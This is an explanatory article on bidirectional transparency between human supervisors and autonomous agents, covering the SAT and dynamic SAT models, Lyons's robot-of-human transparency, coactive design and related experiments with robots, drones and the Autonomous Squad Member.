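# Bidirectional transparency between human supervisors and autonomous agents

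## How agent transparency began as one-way reporting

Bidirectional transparency means that a person and an autonomous agent each disclose their goals, reasoning and expectations to the other. An agent here is software or a robot that pursues goals and chooses its actions with some independence. The supervisor is the person who directs, approves or monitors the agent and holds final authority. The idea grew out of research on agent transparency, which covered only what an agent should disclose to its supervisor about its goals, its reasoning and the outcomes it expects. Much of that research came from military laboratories, where planners wanted one person to oversee robots and drones without steering each by hand. Researchers only later developed disclosure in the other direction, in which the supervisor makes their own intent, priorities and limits clear to the agent.

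In the basic arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, a person monitors the agent's actions, receives feedback and gives the next commands (Bhaskara, 2017, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*). The more the agent does alone, the more the supervisor's job consists of watching. But as automation becomes more dependable, its supervisor becomes less likely to notice critical information and to step in effectively when something fails. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, calls this the automation conundrum.

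A supervisor who cannot see an agent's reasons may rely on the agent too much or too little. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, takes its terms for these errors from earlier work on automation. Misuse is over-reliance, as when the supervisor grows complacent, overlooks a problem because no alarm sounded, or follows a suggestion despite signs that it is wrong. Disuse is neglecting an agent that is right, most often after a run of false alarms. Trust calibration means relying on the agent when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The report sorts the outcomes using terms from signal detection theory, a method for scoring yes-or-no judgements made under uncertainty.

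| | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is right | Proper use (hit) | Disuse (miss) |
| Agent is wrong | Misuse (false alarm) | Proper disuse (correct rejection) |

They also list a case in which the agent is wrong and the supervisor intervenes but makes the wrong correction. A person can know that an agent has erred without knowing what to do instead. The table also implies that a good display should sometimes lower trust. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because someone who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

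### Situation awareness and the SAT model

The Army researchers started from the engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness to work out what a display should contain. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of a changing environment, and Endsley divides it into three levels. At level 1, the person perceives the relevant elements. A military pilot, for example, sees three enemy aircraft and notes their speed and location. At level 2, the person understands what the elements mean together, so the pilot infers the aircraft's objective from where they are and how closely they fly. At level 3, the person projects what will happen next, such as how likely an attack is. Each level builds on the one below, so a pilot who overlooks one of the aircraft will probably misread the formation and make a less accurate forecast.

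Chen and colleagues' Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model applies this division to the information an agent displays. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and plans, such as a proposed route drawn as a dashed line on a map. Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints and opportunities it took into account, such as fuel limits, terrain and risk. Level 3 covers the consequences the agent predicts, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions.

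A design by Kilgore and Voshell, included in the 2014 report, shows why level 2 is useful. Each unmanned vehicle has an icon that is larger the sooner the vehicle can reach the target, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. If the agent recommends a distant vehicle because the nearest one lacks the right equipment, the supervisor can see why at a glance. Without the opacity cue, the recommendation would look like a mistake, and the supervisor might override it.

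Unlike Endsley's levels, which are cumulative phases of one person's understanding, the SAT levels are independent kinds of information, so a display can carry some of them without the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an emergency a supervisor may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome (levels 1 and 3), not the reasoning. Nobody had tested that suggestion by 2017, according to Bhaskara. The usual experimental method is poorly suited to testing it because experimenters add information cumulatively, as they did in all 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed. The levels also overlap in the 2014 report, which lists the agent's record of past performance under both level 2 and level 3.

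### The Autonomous Squad Member

Army researchers tested the model on the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot and drives itself toward a rally point. Two other projects, RoboLeader and IMPACT, also tested one-way SAT displays. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which reviews all three projects, gives the fullest account of the robot. The robot combines information about its surroundings with the results of its past actions, its remaining resources and its estimate of what the soldiers are doing. It uses this information to rank competing "motivators", such as time and the preservation of resources. It then selects an action, such as driving around an obstacle or seeking cover, and predicts how much time or other resources the action will take.

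The soldier follows all this on a screen with an "at a glance" panel in the upper left corner, where icons represent the robot's plan, its top motivator and its predicted outcome. In the version Bhaskara describes, red blocks beside the outcome icon show the expected drain on resources, with one block for low, two for moderate and three for severe. Half-transparent blocks indicate uncertainty, so one solid block and one half-transparent block mean that a low drain is certain and a moderate one is possible. A wide, faint halo around a hazard means that the robot's estimate of the hazard's location is imprecise.

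Researchers in this field judge such displays with a fairly standard set of instruments, and Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, used versions of all of them in a single experiment:

- Freeze probes measure situation awareness: the experimenter pauses the simulation and asks the participant what is happening, why, and what will happen next. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT).
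- The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire on which participants rate their own workload under six headings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance.
- The Jian trust scale, from 2000, asks how far a participant trusts an automated system, and Army researchers often use a version with separate ratings for gathering information, analysing it, suggesting decisions and carrying them out.
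- The Godspeed questionnaire asks how humanlike, animate, likeable, intelligent and safe a robot seems.
- Eye tracking records pupil size, blinks and fixations (the moments when the gaze rests on one spot) as signs of mental effort that do not depend on the participant's own report.

In an early trial of the robot's display, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, 2015) divided 45 college students into three groups. The first saw the robot's current status, the second also saw its reasoning, and the third saw all of this plus its projections and uncertainty. The groups did not differ in situation awareness or workload. Trust rose over the session only in the group that saw reasoning without projections.

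Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) got clearer results in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*. Their 60 participants watched the robot's screen while looking out for threats in a virtual environment. Each used four displays, in an order the experimenters varied. The basic display showed level 1 information. The reasoning display added the robot's top motivator, and the prediction display added its forecasts, including its resource use and time to the destination. The uncertainty display added its uncertainty about the information on the screen.

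Participants knew the robot's current status about equally well with all four displays. With the prediction display, they understood the robot's reasons better than with the reasoning display, and they predicted its future state better than with either the reasoning display or the basic one. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports effect sizes (eta squared) of .061 and .066 for situation awareness, meaning that the choice of display accounted for six or seven per cent of the variation in scores. The effect on trust was somewhat larger, at .097. Trust was highest with the prediction display, and significantly higher than with the basic and reasoning displays. Adding uncertainty information did not improve situation awareness, and trust fell slightly but not significantly. Participants reported the same workload with all four displays.

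Part of the gain in prediction is almost guaranteed, since a question about the robot's future is easier to answer when the screen shows the robot's forecast. The gain in understanding its reasons is more interesting, because the motivator icon alone did not produce it. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016) had tested the same kinds of display in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, and Bhaskara reports that they found comprehension was no better with the reasoning display than with the basic one. People may work out why a robot acts partly from the gains and losses it predicts. Alternatively, the reasoning display may have added little new information, because according to the 2018 account, the basic display already included an icon for the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning.

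Although participants did not report a higher workload with the richer displays, Selkowitz and colleagues recorded more "cognitive processing". Van de Merwe and colleagues likewise cite an eye-tracking experiment with the squad robot in which fixations on the display grew longer as it showed more information. People seem to have put more effort into reading the screen without feeling busier.

The experiment could not show whether the participants' higher trust was well calibrated. They only monitored the robot and never had to accept or overrule its choices, so none of the four outcomes in the table above could occur.

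The wider literature supports a cautious version of the same result. Across 17 experiments, van de Merwe and colleagues found an overall trend in favour of transparency. Situation awareness improved in some experiments and was unaffected in others, while mental workload rose in only two. Twelve of the 17 used students or other lay people for tasks that trained operators would normally do. A later dissertation on autonomous collision avoidance, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, also found that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload.

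### Push, pull and the missing channel

One icon on the squad robot's screen showed the robot's estimate of what the soldiers were doing, which was one of the inputs to its plans. If the squad had stopped to take cover and the icon showed it advancing, a soldier could tell that the robot would base its next decision on a wrong estimate. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* presents the icon as an initial step toward bidirectional transparency. Soldiers could see the estimate but had no control for correcting it. The researchers planned to add controls later, for instance to change the priority of the robot's constraints.

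Exchanges between a person and an agent also differ in who starts them. Either side can push information by volunteering it, as the squad robot does whenever it updates its icons, or pull information by asking for it. A supervisor might ask the agent why it chose a route, and an agent might ask the supervisor which of two goals matters more. But people don't always ask questions when they can. Wright and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Fong and colleagues in which people remotely guided a robot through a congested area, and the person and the robot could question each other. Most participants answered the robot's questions, though some finished what they were doing first, but none asked it any. They said they could infer the robot's state from its performance, but their answers also revealed misconceptions about how it worked.

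In a mixed-initiative system, a person and an agent make decisions together, and either can take the lead. The simplest kind of agent reports critical information as it comes up, or asks for clarification when a situation is unclear. A more independent agent takes over in circumstances its designers have defined, such as when the supervisor is overloaded, and hands back control once the subtask is complete. The most independent kind monitors the task continuously and compares its own capabilities with the person's before deciding whether to act. In military systems, the human usually remains the final authority in all three cases.

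That authority is hard to exercise through a display that only reports. An agent can reason well from a wrong idea of what its supervisor wants. The 2018 review describes an agent whose plan rests on three constraints, x, y and z. The supervisor knows from intelligence reports, which the agent cannot access, that z is unimportant. Because the agent discloses its reasoning, the supervisor can see that the plan is worse than it needs to be. But to improve the plan, the supervisor must also be able to tell the agent to ignore z, and the three SAT levels describe only information that the agent gives out. In 2014, Chen and colleagues recommended that interfaces let operators modify an agent's assumptions, a property they called directability, but they did not include it in the model. The dynamic SAT model of 2018 was an attempt to add it.

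The 2014 plans for the squad robot called for the soldier to look for discrepancies between the robot's progress and the soldier's own intent. If the robot put speed first when the squad needed to save fuel, the screen could correctly show its plan, reasons and forecasts, but the error would continue until a soldier noticed it and found some way other than the screen to stop the robot.

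## Lyons's 2013 model, in which the robot shows what it knows about the human

The squad robot's icon for what the soldiers were doing is an example of a kind of transparency that Joseph Lyons, of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, had described a few years earlier. In *Being Transparent about Transparency*, Lyons (2013) argued that earlier work had treated transparency too narrowly, as explanations of odd behaviour, reliability figures or accounts of how a system analyses data. He divided the information a person needs into robot-to-human transparency, which is what the robot reports about itself and its surroundings, and robot-of-human transparency, which is what it reports about the person it works with. He called each factor within these two categories a "model", meaning a body of information for the robot to convey.

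### What the robot reports about itself

The robot-to-human family has four models. The intentional model covers why designers built the robot and how it behaves toward people in general. A robot's appearance can hint at its purpose, but users of a system built into a car have no such hint and need to learn its purpose some other way. If the robot can override a human instruction, users should know when and why it might do so.

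The task model covers the robot's current task, goals, progress, errors and abilities in current conditions. Lyons's example is a search-and-rescue robot that flies to a site, looks for victims, checks them for signs of life, notifies emergency staff and returns to base. If it hovers in one spot for a long time, an operator who knows its current task will leave it alone if it is checking for signs of life, but suspect a fault if it is supposed to be flying home. The robot should also report that its sensors detect life signs less reliably in mountains, so that the operator can send a different aircraft or a human search party, or continue with lower expectations.

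The analytical model covers the principles behind the robot's decisions. Suppose a robot locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this, and knows that someone has compromised the ground sensors, can do more of the steering by hand. The environment model covers terrain, weather, threats and time limits. For example, if hostile fire forces the robot to climb, it should report that its sensors work less well at the new altitude.

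Much of this overlaps with the SAT model's levels for current status and reasoning. Lyons also includes the robot's general purpose but has no separate heading for predicted outcomes, which are level 3 of the SAT model.

### What the robot reports about the person

The robot-of-human family has two models. The teamwork model covers which tasks belong to the robot and which to the human, and how much autonomy the robot currently has. Lyons borrows a scheme from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), which separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and grades automation from full human control to full autonomy. A person who can see how tasks are currently divided can predict some of the robot's actions.

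The human state model covers the person's cognitive, emotional and physical condition. Lyons gives an example of each. When the robot detects that the operator is overloaded, it might recommend that it take on more of the work until the operator recovers. When it detects frustration, anger or fear, it might ask whether the operator needs help or more information. When it detects fatigue, it might alert the operator, or even take control if the fatigue could endanger someone. Carmakers were already developing such systems for drowsy drivers.

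Lyons also writes that such systems need to understand the human user's goals, but neither of his two robot-of-human models includes those goals, and he describes no way for the user to state them. He suggests that people should be able to switch between levels of automation, and that a display might let them change the division of labour. Those controls determine who does a task, but don't convey what the person wants the task to achieve or what they would give up for it.

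Designers can provide transparency through training as well as through the interface. Background training is suited to teaching the robot's purpose and analytical principles, while exercises with the robot can teach people how it divides work and responds to their condition. Lyons advised caution about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, because a deep understanding of the robot could change how much people rely on it. This caution applies to most experiments on the SAT model, because their participants were students.

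### Shared intent and shared awareness

A year later, *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context* (Lyons and Havig, 2014) defined transparency as a method for establishing shared intent and shared awareness between a human and a machine, and proposed ways to build each.

For shared intent, they focused on helping the person understand why the robot acts. A robot's appearance should match its function, and its gaze can signal what it is attending to. Above all, it should explain departures from the plan. Their example is a robotic aircraft that leaves its planned route while looking for survivors after a typhoon. If its supervisors don't know why, they may override a good decision. Another suggestion was that a robot could describe its recommendation as serving the person's interests, based on its assessment of the person's goals. This would tell the person that the robot had assessed their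 goals but not what it had concluded, so they couldn't check the assessment.

For shared awareness, their proposals are more concrete:

- A process map shows the steps of the task, with a marker on the current step and an indication of which steps belong to the robot and which to the human.
- A status board, like one in a hospital ward, puts the most urgent facts about each vehicle first, such as low fuel.
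- A quick spoken debrief covers when the mission changed, why it changed, and what the robot did or did not accomplish as a result. The person then goes back to the original planning interface to make a new plan.
- If the signal drops, a map shows the range of places where the vehicle could be, based on its past waypoints.

Lyons and Havig wanted the robot to display the person's workload, stress and performance trends, but they proposed no method. They offered all these ideas as a basis for discussion and later testing. Nearly all the information in their proposals goes from the robot to the human, even though they use the word "shared".

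### Three meanings of "bidirectional"

Writers on human-robot teams have used "bidirectional" for at least three different arrangements:

- The robot displays its beliefs about the human, as in Lyons's robot-of-human family.
- The human tells the robot their intent, including priorities and limits.
- The human and the robot exchange such information throughout the task, and each corrects the other's mistakes.

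For example, an operator might be supervising a search drone at the end of a long shift. The drone's software infers from her slow responses that she is tired, and her screen correctly shows both her fatigue and the current division of labour. Ten minutes ago, she heard on the radio that the missing hikers had been heading for a river, and she now wants to search the riverbank first. She hasn't told the drone, so it continues to cover the whole area evenly. Her screen shows both of Lyons's robot-of-human factors, but nothing on it reveals that her plan and the drone's now differ.

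If the screen also showed that the drone estimates her priority to be even coverage, she could see at once that the estimate is wrong. But like the soldiers with the squad robot's icon, she would have no control for correcting it. She could fly the drone to the river by hand, but that would change its position without changing its estimate, and it might resume the even search as soon as she let go. The software might also classify the detour as a tired person's mistake and take control, as Lyons allows when fatigue creates a danger.

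She needs a control for entering the new priority, but with only that control she would not know whether the drone had interpreted her entry correctly or whether her new plan was any good. If the exchange continued, the drone would report its revised plan and warn her that trees along the river block its camera. She could then correct her plan by sending a ground party to the river and returning the drone to its even search.

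The squad robot's icon and its planned controls match the first two arrangements. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* also looks ahead to the third, in which each side corrects errors in the other's reasoning. In the later paper *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues, including Lyons, say that transparency is bidirectional when both humans and agents can get the information they need about the team, understand it and project what follows. They report that far fewer studies have looked at transparency from user to agent. They add that researchers still need to work out how a person who disagrees with an agent about the best action can justify a choice in a form the agent can use.

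An exercise robot called Gymmy combines several of these elements. *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (Aharony, Krakovski and Edan, 2024) describes two versions built for older adults. Both demonstrated exercises and counted correct repetitions. The basic version set the number of repetitions at random. The fuller version based it on the trainee's performance and explained each change, for example that it was adding repetitions because the last exercise had gone well. Halfway through, it asked whether the trainee wanted more repetitions, fewer or the same. In one session a trainee chose to stay at ten, and the robot stopped making its own adjustments.

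Twenty-one residents of an independent-living facility, aged 75 to 85, tried both versions. They rated the fuller version significantly more useful than the basic one (5.8 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale). They also completed more of their repetitions with it (73 per cent against 65), but this difference was not significant. Aharony and colleagues left out four people who had not noticed a difference between the versions, and two more because of technical faults. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of transparency, because a trainer that adapts to the person would probably seem more useful than one that picks numbers at random, even if it explained nothing.

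Research on shared autonomy provides better evidence that displaying a robot's belief helps people notice it. In shared autonomy, a person and a robot control a movement together, and the robot infers the person's goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested robot motion designed to reveal the inferred goal. Its 20 participants correctly identified that goal in 54 per cent of trials with ordinary motion and 96 per cent with moderately revealing motion. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) found that feedback about the robot's inference reduced how much corrective input people gave. However, a person in shared autonomy can already correct the robot by steering, whereas the search operator with a display but no control for her priorities has no such means.

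### Earlier demands on both sides

The idea that people and machines should be legible to each other is older than Lyons's model. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) asked for two properties, both in the machine. Users should be able to see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and to redirect it when they need to.

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, started from how people work together. They argued that joint activity rests on a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination. Each party must be predictable, accept direction from the others, and maintain common ground, which is the knowledge and assumptions they share. Each must also correct mistaken beliefs when it finds them, and signal before leaving the activity.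 For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to warn others that the car will no longer behave as they expect. By this standard, the search operator broke the compact when she changed her priorities without saying so, even if she had good reasons for the change.

Most of the work in the ten challenges still falls to the agent, which must model the other participants' intentions, interpret their signals, negotiate goals and help direct attention. Klein and colleagues wanted agents to conform to operators' needs rather than the reverse. The human must keep to the compact and help limit the effort of coordinating.

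Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, made the human side more explicit. Their method for designing human-robot systems starts from the ways in which the two parties depend on each other, and it gives each requirement two halves:

| Requirement | One half | The complementary half |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Make one's status and knowledge visible | Notice and interpret the other's signals |
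| Predictability | Act so that others can rely on one's actions | Take the other's actions into account when planning |
| Directability | Direct the other | Accept direction from the other |

Both halves apply to the human as well as the robot. Johnson and colleagues point out that the 2004 directability challenge required only agents to be directable. In their version, a robot can also direct a person, though often by mild means such as a suggestion or a warning, so the supervisor keeps final authority.

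Their example of a blind person with a guide dog shows why delegating a task creates a need for the human to share information. Because the person relies on the dog to navigate, they now also need to control where it goes. Likewise, an operator who hands route planning to a drone now needs to tell it what the route is for.

### Distraction and intrusion

A display that reports the user's own state may distract them from the task, and overloaded operators have the least attention to spare for it. Lyons warned that too much information, or an unintuitive display, can confuse and frustrate people. Lyons and Havig added that irrelevant information can increase uncertainty, and cited evidence that automated tools work better when they are polite and avoid interrupting. A simple alarm is a poor solution because fixed thresholds tend to trigger either too early or too late, as Klein and colleagues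 observed. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide enough observability for the task instead of as much as possible.

The recent experiments in shared autonomy support that advice. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, people correctly identified the robot's goal 96 per cent of the time when its motion was moderately revealing and 99 per cent when it was as revealing as possible, and they rated the collaboration about the same in both cases. The robot conveyed its belief through movement, so people had no extra panel to read. An estimate of someone's stress seems harder to convey this way.

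Neither of Lyons's papers discusses privacy, which is a separate problem. Arguably, the monitoring is what intrudes, and the display only lets the person see what the robot has inferred. This argument is strongest when nobody else can see the result. An operator may reasonably object if a commander or employer can also see their fatigue score and use it to judge them.

In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), 31 of 40 participants preferred a robot that adapted to the emotions an AI model detected in them over one that did not. But the model had more difficulty inferring the emotions that participants reported. A robot that mistakes concentration for anger may offer unwanted help, and if it does not show the person what it inferred, they may never learn why it offered.

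## The dynamic SAT model, in which both sides report throughout the task

The search operator and her drone needed a continuing exchange in which each could correct the other. Army researchers Jessie Chen, Shan Lakhmani and four co-authors proposed a model of such an exchange in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, published online in February 2018. Their dynamic SAT model keeps the three kinds of information from the 2014 model. It adds an account of how a change in one kind affects the other two, and a requirement that the human disclose goals, reasoning and projections to the agent, as the agent does to the human.

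Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues thought the original model might not be enough for complex military work, in which people and agents change plans mid-mission. They also expected agents to get better at learning from people. The revised model applies mainly to agents that can learn from human input, or at least understand it.

### Three components and six links

The model divides an agent's decision-making into three components that correspond to the three SAT levels: goals and actions, reasoning, and projections. Projections include the agent's own limitations, such as how likely it is to make an error.

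Three "feed-forward" links lead from the plan toward the prediction. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary autonomous vehicle that must visit a tree and a sign and decides to drive to the tree first.

- Goals and actions affect projections, because choosing a plan limits the outcomes the agent can expect. The vehicle now predicts that it will reach the tree, and that it will not reach the sign.
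- Goals and actions affect reasoning, because the plan determines which constraints matter. The vehicle concentrates on whatever helps or hinders a drive to the tree.
- Reasoning affects projections, because a new constraint changes the forecast. When the vehicle meets an obstruction on the way, it revises its prediction to take the obstruction into account.

The vehicle reaches the tree and turns toward the sign. Three feedback links now become active, leading from the agent's predictions and experience back to its plan.

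- Projections affect reasoning, because the agent learns from how its earlier predictions turned out. The vehicle knows more about the terrain and its own handling, and it treats the obstruction as something to avoid.
- Reasoning affects goals and actions, because a better understanding of the constraints can suggest a different plan or even a different goal. The vehicle picks a route to the sign that goes around the obstruction.
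- Projections affect goals and actions directly when events don't match the forecast. The vehicle predicted that it would reach the sign, but it is stuck in a mud puddle, so it makes getting out of the mud its new goal.

The new goal activates the feed-forward links again, because the vehicle must now consider different constraints and predict a different outcome. "Feedback" here means the effect of the agent's own predictions and experience on its plans, and comments from a person enter the model separately.

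The model is conceptual. It has no equations and does not specify how a program should carry out each link. In the 2014 model the three levels were independent, so a designer could leave one out of a display. In the dynamic model, a change in one component can make the displayed information about the other two out of date. A screen that showed the stuck vehicle's new goal next to its old arrival time would mislead the supervisor, even though each item was correct when it first appeared.

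### Teamwork transparency

Besides knowing how to do the task, people who work well together know who is responsible for what, how their jobs depend on each other, and what each colleague tends to do. Research on human teams links this knowledge to better prediction and coordination, and Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues want human-agent teams to have it too. They call disclosing this knowledge teamwork transparency. In Lyons's team factor, the robot displays which tasks belong to whom. Teamwork transparency extends this responsibility to both sides, so the human and the agent each keep the other informed about their own tasks and their contributions to shared ones.

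Suppose someone supervises the vehicle on its way to the sign. The vehicle steers, the supervisor decides whether a detour is worth the time, and one of them should be checking for soft ground. If each assumes the other is doing it, the vehicle can end up in the mud even though both know the goal and the route. A display of the division of labour could reveal that neither is checking. The display would have to change during the drive, because in the model an agent can change its role as the situation changes.

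### The privileged loop

The environment influences the agent's decisions, as the mud did, but a human teammate can influence them in more ways. The human can intervene at any time to give input on the plan, question the reasoning or add information about the likely outcome. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues call this a privileged loop. The vehicle's supervisor might tell it to visit the sign first or ask why it is avoiding a shortcut. A warning from the supervisor that the track floods after rain could have kept the vehicle out of the mud.

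A supervisor can intervene usefully only if the agent is transparent about what information it is considering and how it is using it. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues also want the supervisor to be able to adjust each component of the display, which they call "tweaking", for example to correct something the agent has misunderstood or to add an instruction or fact it lacked. The squad robot's screen did not meet this standard.

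It is less clear how a supervisor would adjust a projection. Overwriting the vehicle's forecast with an earlier arrival time would not make it arrive sooner. A supervisor who doubts a forecast usually knows something about its inputs, such as a road that has reopened, so a useful control would let the supervisor change the input and have the agent recalculate. The supervisor's correction may also be wrong. In the 2018 paper, each side is expected to correct the other's errors, but there is no procedure for settling a disagreement beyond giving the human the privileged loop.

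### A ground robot late for the bridge

*Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) gives a military example of the privileged loop. An agent has chosen a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot falls behind schedule and the surveillance becomes more urgent. The supervisor can raise the importance of timeliness, let the agent produce a new plan, and then assess it. Or they can propose a plan themselves, such as redirecting a drone to the bridge, and let the agent assess its implications.

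A calculation with made-up numbers shows the effect of raising the importance of timeliness. Suppose the agent rates each vehicle from 0 to 10 on timeliness and on concealment, multiplies each rating by a weight for its importance, and picks the vehicle with the higher total.

| | Timeliness | Concealment | Total with weights of 0.3 for timeliness and 0.7 for concealment | Total with weights of 0.7 for timeliness and 0.3 for concealment |
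|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot | 3 | 9 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Drone | 9 | 4 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The agent correctly calculates that the ground robot is the better choice under the original weights. Its plan is wrong because those weights no longer match what the supervisor wants. Once the supervisor swaps the weights, the same calculation selects the drone.

Proposing the drone directly results in the same choice of vehicle but doesn't change the agent's understanding of the priorities, just as flying the search drone by hand doesn't. Changing a weight also affects later decisions, which is useful if the urgency lasts and harmful if the supervisor forgets to change it back. But a supervisor who knows that a drone is idle nearby may find it much quicker to suggest that drone than to work out which weight is wrong. The agent can then check facts that the supervisor may have missed, such as whether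 the drone has enough fuel.

### The argument for human disclosure

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues argue that an agent cannot optimise its plans without understanding the human's intent, constraints and overall objective. Their argument can be broken down into three premises and a conclusion:

1. The best plan depends on the objective.
2. Objectives change during a mission.
3. The agent cannot observe the human's intent.
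4. So the human must disclose it, and must go on disclosing it as it changes.

Premise 1 is true whenever different objectives favour different plans, as they do at the bridge. If the drone were both faster and better hidden, it would be the best choice under any weights, and the supervisor wouldn't need to state a preference. But military objectives usually involve trade-offs. Barnes and colleagues give the example of taking an objective in the shortest time with the least loss of life. They also explain that "commander's intent", in military usage, means the overall aim rather than the plan for achieving it. Subordinates are told the aim so that they can abandon the plan if they find a better one, which an agent that knows only the plan can't do.

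Premise 2 needs a distinction between objectives and circumstances. The vehicle that got stuck on its way to the sign faced new circumstances, but it could form a new plan without help because its mission was still to visit the tree and the sign. At the bridge, the robot's delay was also a change of circumstances, which the agent could detect. The increase in urgency was a change in what people wanted, and the agent might have no way to detect that. Barnes and colleagues expect most situations to require only minor adjustments, with rapid changes when something unexpected happens. This supports a duty for the supervisor to report changes of intent when they occur, but not to report constantly.

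Premise 3 is the weakest as it stands. People can't observe each other's intentions either, but they infer them all the time, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Software can do some of this. Barnes and colleagues point out that someone who tells a robot to put down a glass of water does not want it to drop the glass, and that a good assistant would look for a table and ask only if there was no obvious place. They also describe PsychSim, a program in which simulated teachers, pupils and a bully act on their beliefs about one another. In a later scout game, robots inferred a commander's priorities from the commander's choices.

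Inference from past behaviour is least reliable when the person has just changed their mind because of something the agent doesn't know. The agent at the bridge might have learned on earlier missions that its supervisor prefers concealment, which would make it more confident in the ground robot just when the supervisor had come to want speed. The argument needs only the narrower premise that an agent cannot reliably infer a change of intent caused by information it lacks. This premise supports a narrower conclusion, that the human must disclose the changes the agent would otherwise miss. The human can leave much of the rest to inference, as long as the agent displays what it has inferred and the human can correct it.

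### Whether disclosure is worth the effort

Even when the agent would benefit from knowing the supervisor's intent, communicating that intent takes time. The supervisor has to notice that their intent has changed, put the change into a form the agent can use, and check that the agent has understood it. For a short task, accepting a mediocre plan or taking over by hand may be quicker.

In *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency* (2019), Scali and Macredie argue that time pressure, unpredictability and having many things to track can all make transparency break down, because human capacity for taking in information is fixed. In their example, a software navigator tells the human pilot of a vehicle which points to visit. When there are only a few points, the navigator can give their exact positions and the order of the visits. When new points arrive too fast for that, it could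 switch to a coarser description, giving the exact position of the next point and only the density of the others. The pilot would need to have practised with both descriptions beforehand. Scali and Macredie presented this as a hypothesis for later experiments. They focused on the agent's reports, but the same limits apply to a supervisor who has to compose reports as well as read them.

Experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that helps a person guide a convoy of robotic vehicles, show that adding information to an agent's reports can make them less useful. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe three versions of the reports. One only recommended a change of route, another added a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and the third also said when RoboLeader had received the information. In the first experiment, participants had information about their original route but not about the alternative.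 Adding the reason made them less complacent and improved their choice of route without increasing their reported workload. Adding the time undid most of the benefit, perhaps because participants found the time hard to interpret.

In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons no longer clearly helped. They seemed to worsen performance among people who had rated themselves as prone to complacency. The value of an explanation therefore appears to depend on what its reader already knows. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues use this to argue that supervisors should also inform the agent. If supervisors told the agent what they already knew and what they needed, it could leave out unnecessary information, and the shorter reports might make up for the time spent informing it. This is plausible, but neither RoboLeader experiment tested it, because the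 experimenters chose the amount of information in advance.

Stating their priorities first might also protect supervisors from being swayed by an agent's recommendation. The 2018 paper cites a 1997 study of flight-planning software by Smith, McCoy and Layton. When the software made a poor suggestion, 36 per cent of the participants who saw it before exploring the options themselves chose it. A system that asked for the supervisor's priorities before displaying a plan would at least make the supervisor think about the problem first. However, most participants rejected the poor suggestion, and the study did not test whether stating priorities helps.

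### Final authority and symmetry

In the diagrams of the dynamic SAT model, the human and the agent share the same three kinds of information, but the human can change the agent's plan, reasoning and projections, while the agent can only tell the human things that may influence the human's decision. Barnes and colleagues call the human the "senior partner" and regard human teams as an imperfect metaphor for human-agent teams, because people and agents differ in their abilities and roles.

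This makes the duty to disclose asymmetrical too. The agent must explain itself so that the supervisor can decide whether to approve its plan. The supervisor doesn't need the agent's approval, so the supervisor's disclosures matter only as far as they improve the agent's work. A supervisor can legitimately order the drone to the bridge without giving a reason, and may have good grounds for withholding it, such as secrecy. But the agent then has to guess whether the order reflects a lasting change of priorities or a single exception.

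Authority to intervene at any time is also less useful when there is little time to act. Barnes and colleagues discuss driverless cars, in which a display that suggests an immediate action may prompt the driver to intervene badly or too late. They conclude that emergency responses are probably best left to automation, while people supervise slower decisions such as how to avoid a traffic jam. For the fastest decisions, a supervisor would therefore have to express their intent beforehand, through the limits and priorities they give the agent.

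### What researchers had built and tested

The experiments behind the 2018 paper tested information passing from agent to human. Barnes and colleagues, who include two of the paper's main authors, acknowledge that participants also made static decisions, and that each trial was "a frozen slice of time" that did not depend on the trials before it. The experiments therefore could not measure the main harm that the dynamic model is supposed to prevent, in which an agent misunderstands its supervisor's priorities and makes one bad decision after another. They also could not measure the main benefit it promises, which is that correcting the agent early saves the supervisor effort later.

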